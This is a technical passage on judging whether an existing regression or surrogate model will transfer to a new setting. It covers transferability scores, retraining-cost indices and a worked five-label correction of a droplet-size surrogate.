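A model with a high error in the new setting can still be a good starting point for fine-tuning. Transferability scores estimate how good a starting point it is without doing the fine-tuning. Linear MSE is a simple score for regression. The user runs the existing model on the labelled target cases, fits a linear regression from its outputs or internal features to the labels, and takes the mean squared residual. A low value means the labels are easy to recover from what the model already computes.

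A cross-learning score compares how features relate to labels in two settings. The user trains a model in each setting and tests it in the other. If both models predict well, the relations are similar and pooling the data should help.

The scores can conflict, as the two target settings in the sine example show. In this example, Linear MSE uses the line's predictions, and the last row gives the error that a new line, fitted to the target labels, makes in the original setting.

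| | Instrument adds 0.5 | x from 1.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE of the old line in the target setting | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| Linear MSE | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| MAE of the target line at home | 0.50 | 1.96 |

Cross-learning gives a large difference in both settings, though a single label would be enough to correct the error in the first. Linear MSE is low in both, but this is misleading for the higher range of x, where the regression had to reverse the line's upward slope. The old line's output is x multiplied by 0.865, so a new line fitted directly to x would do just as well, which means the old model contributed nothing. A user should therefore compare any score for the old model with the same score for a model trained only on the target labels.

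Within a new setting, the old model may help with some predictions and not others. *Graph neural processes for molecules*, an earlier study of predicted binding between molecules and proteins, tested several methods, giving each 50 labelled molecules for a new protein. It reports that a fine-tuned network did well however much a molecule differed from those 50. Models trained on the 50 alone reached decent accuracy on molecules with a Tanimoto similarity to them above 0.3 but did poorly on distant ones, so earlier training helped most with the distant molecules.

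The newly labelled examples also have to resemble the cases the user cares about. *ROASMI* describes a model that predicts how long molecules take to pass through a chromatography column, which separates them. Retraining the model on a second dataset helped substantially only when that dataset overlapped with the target data in both chemistry and chromatography. In the best case, retraining on 361 compounds raised the model's rank score from 0.65 to 0.86. In another case, using 90% of a 1,955-compound dataset instead of 10% made no further difference.

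Other scores estimate the resources needed to retrain a model. *Aggregate Representation Measure for Predictive Model Reusability* (Sangarya, Bradford and Kim) measures how much a network's internal representation changes between the old data and the new. This gives an index, computed without retraining, of the training passes, energy and carbon emissions that retraining would involve. The index predicted these reasonably well when the shift was added noise of varying strength. *RESQUE* (Sangarya and Kim, 2025) later extended the idea to new tasks, and its index also closely follows the measured values.

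A model that is easy to adapt may still be inaccurate before it is retrained. If only the instrument changes, the inputs and their representation stay the same, so the earlier index would be zero even though every prediction is wrong by 0.5. These indices help a user who has already decided to retrain choose the starting model that is easiest to adapt. For droplet surrogates, which train in seconds, the measurements cost far more than the computing.

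*ModelLens* (2026) points out that most transferability scores require running every candidate model on the target data, which becomes impractical with tens of thousands of models. A laboratory choosing between three old surrogates, however, can test all three.

A reused model should also save more computing than it took to build. *From random patterns to nanophotonic structures* (2026) trained a surrogate for light fields on random patterns and used it on several kinds of optical structure without retraining. Whether this saves computing overall depends on how much computing each simulation and the training require, and on how many predictions are made later. If training and labels take as much computing as 1,000 simulations, a surrogate used 200 times takes more computing than it saves, however well it transfers.

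### A decision from five labels

Suppose a laboratory's droplet surrogate has an error at home of 8%, measured on surfactants left out of training. The laboratory wants to use the surrogate for a new surfactant across many operating conditions. Its product tolerates an average error of 10%, which happens to equal the competence limit, 1.25 × 8%. The laboratory takes measurements at five randomly chosen conditions.

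| Predicted size, µm | Measured size, µm | Error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 | 28% | 6% |
| 120 | 104 | 15% | 7% |
| 80 | 64 | 25% | 3% |
| 150 | 132 | 14% | 8% |
| 90 | 70 | 29% | 7% |
| Average | | 22% | 6% |

The unadapted model has a competence ratio of 22/8, or 2.8. Five labels are few, but a rough 95% interval for the model's average error is 13% to 31%, entirely above the limit, so the laboratory shouldn't use the model unchanged.

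All five predictions are too high, by similar proportions. The logarithms of measured over predicted size average −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the bias ratio is 3.4. This suggests multiplying every prediction by the same factor, estimated from the five cases as 0.82. The last column corrects each prediction with a factor calculated from the other four cases, so that no factor is tested on a case used to calculate it. This reduces the average error to 6%, with a rough interval from 4% to 9%, and the bias ratio to 0.8.

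The laboratory can therefore start using the corrected model, although the two largest droplets are still larger than predicted after correction and the three smallest are smaller. This could be chance, or the right correction factor could depend on size. A few more random measurements would help show which, and the laboratory can also use them to update the model.

If the five errors had been equally large but in both directions, correcting the predictions by a single factor would not have helped. The laboratory would then label more randomly chosen samples and fine-tune the old model on them. It would also train a model on the new surfactant alone, to check that the old model still helps. Zhang's results make it reasonable to plan for about five labels for a new surfactant and reconsider at 20, but to expect to need more than 20 for a new device.

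A 90% conformal interval needs at least nine labels, and they should be new because the first five were already used to set the correction. If the laboratory wants only a single droplet of a given size, it can skip the evaluation. It can instead measure the droplet produced under the condition the model recommends, then update the model and try again if the size is wrong.
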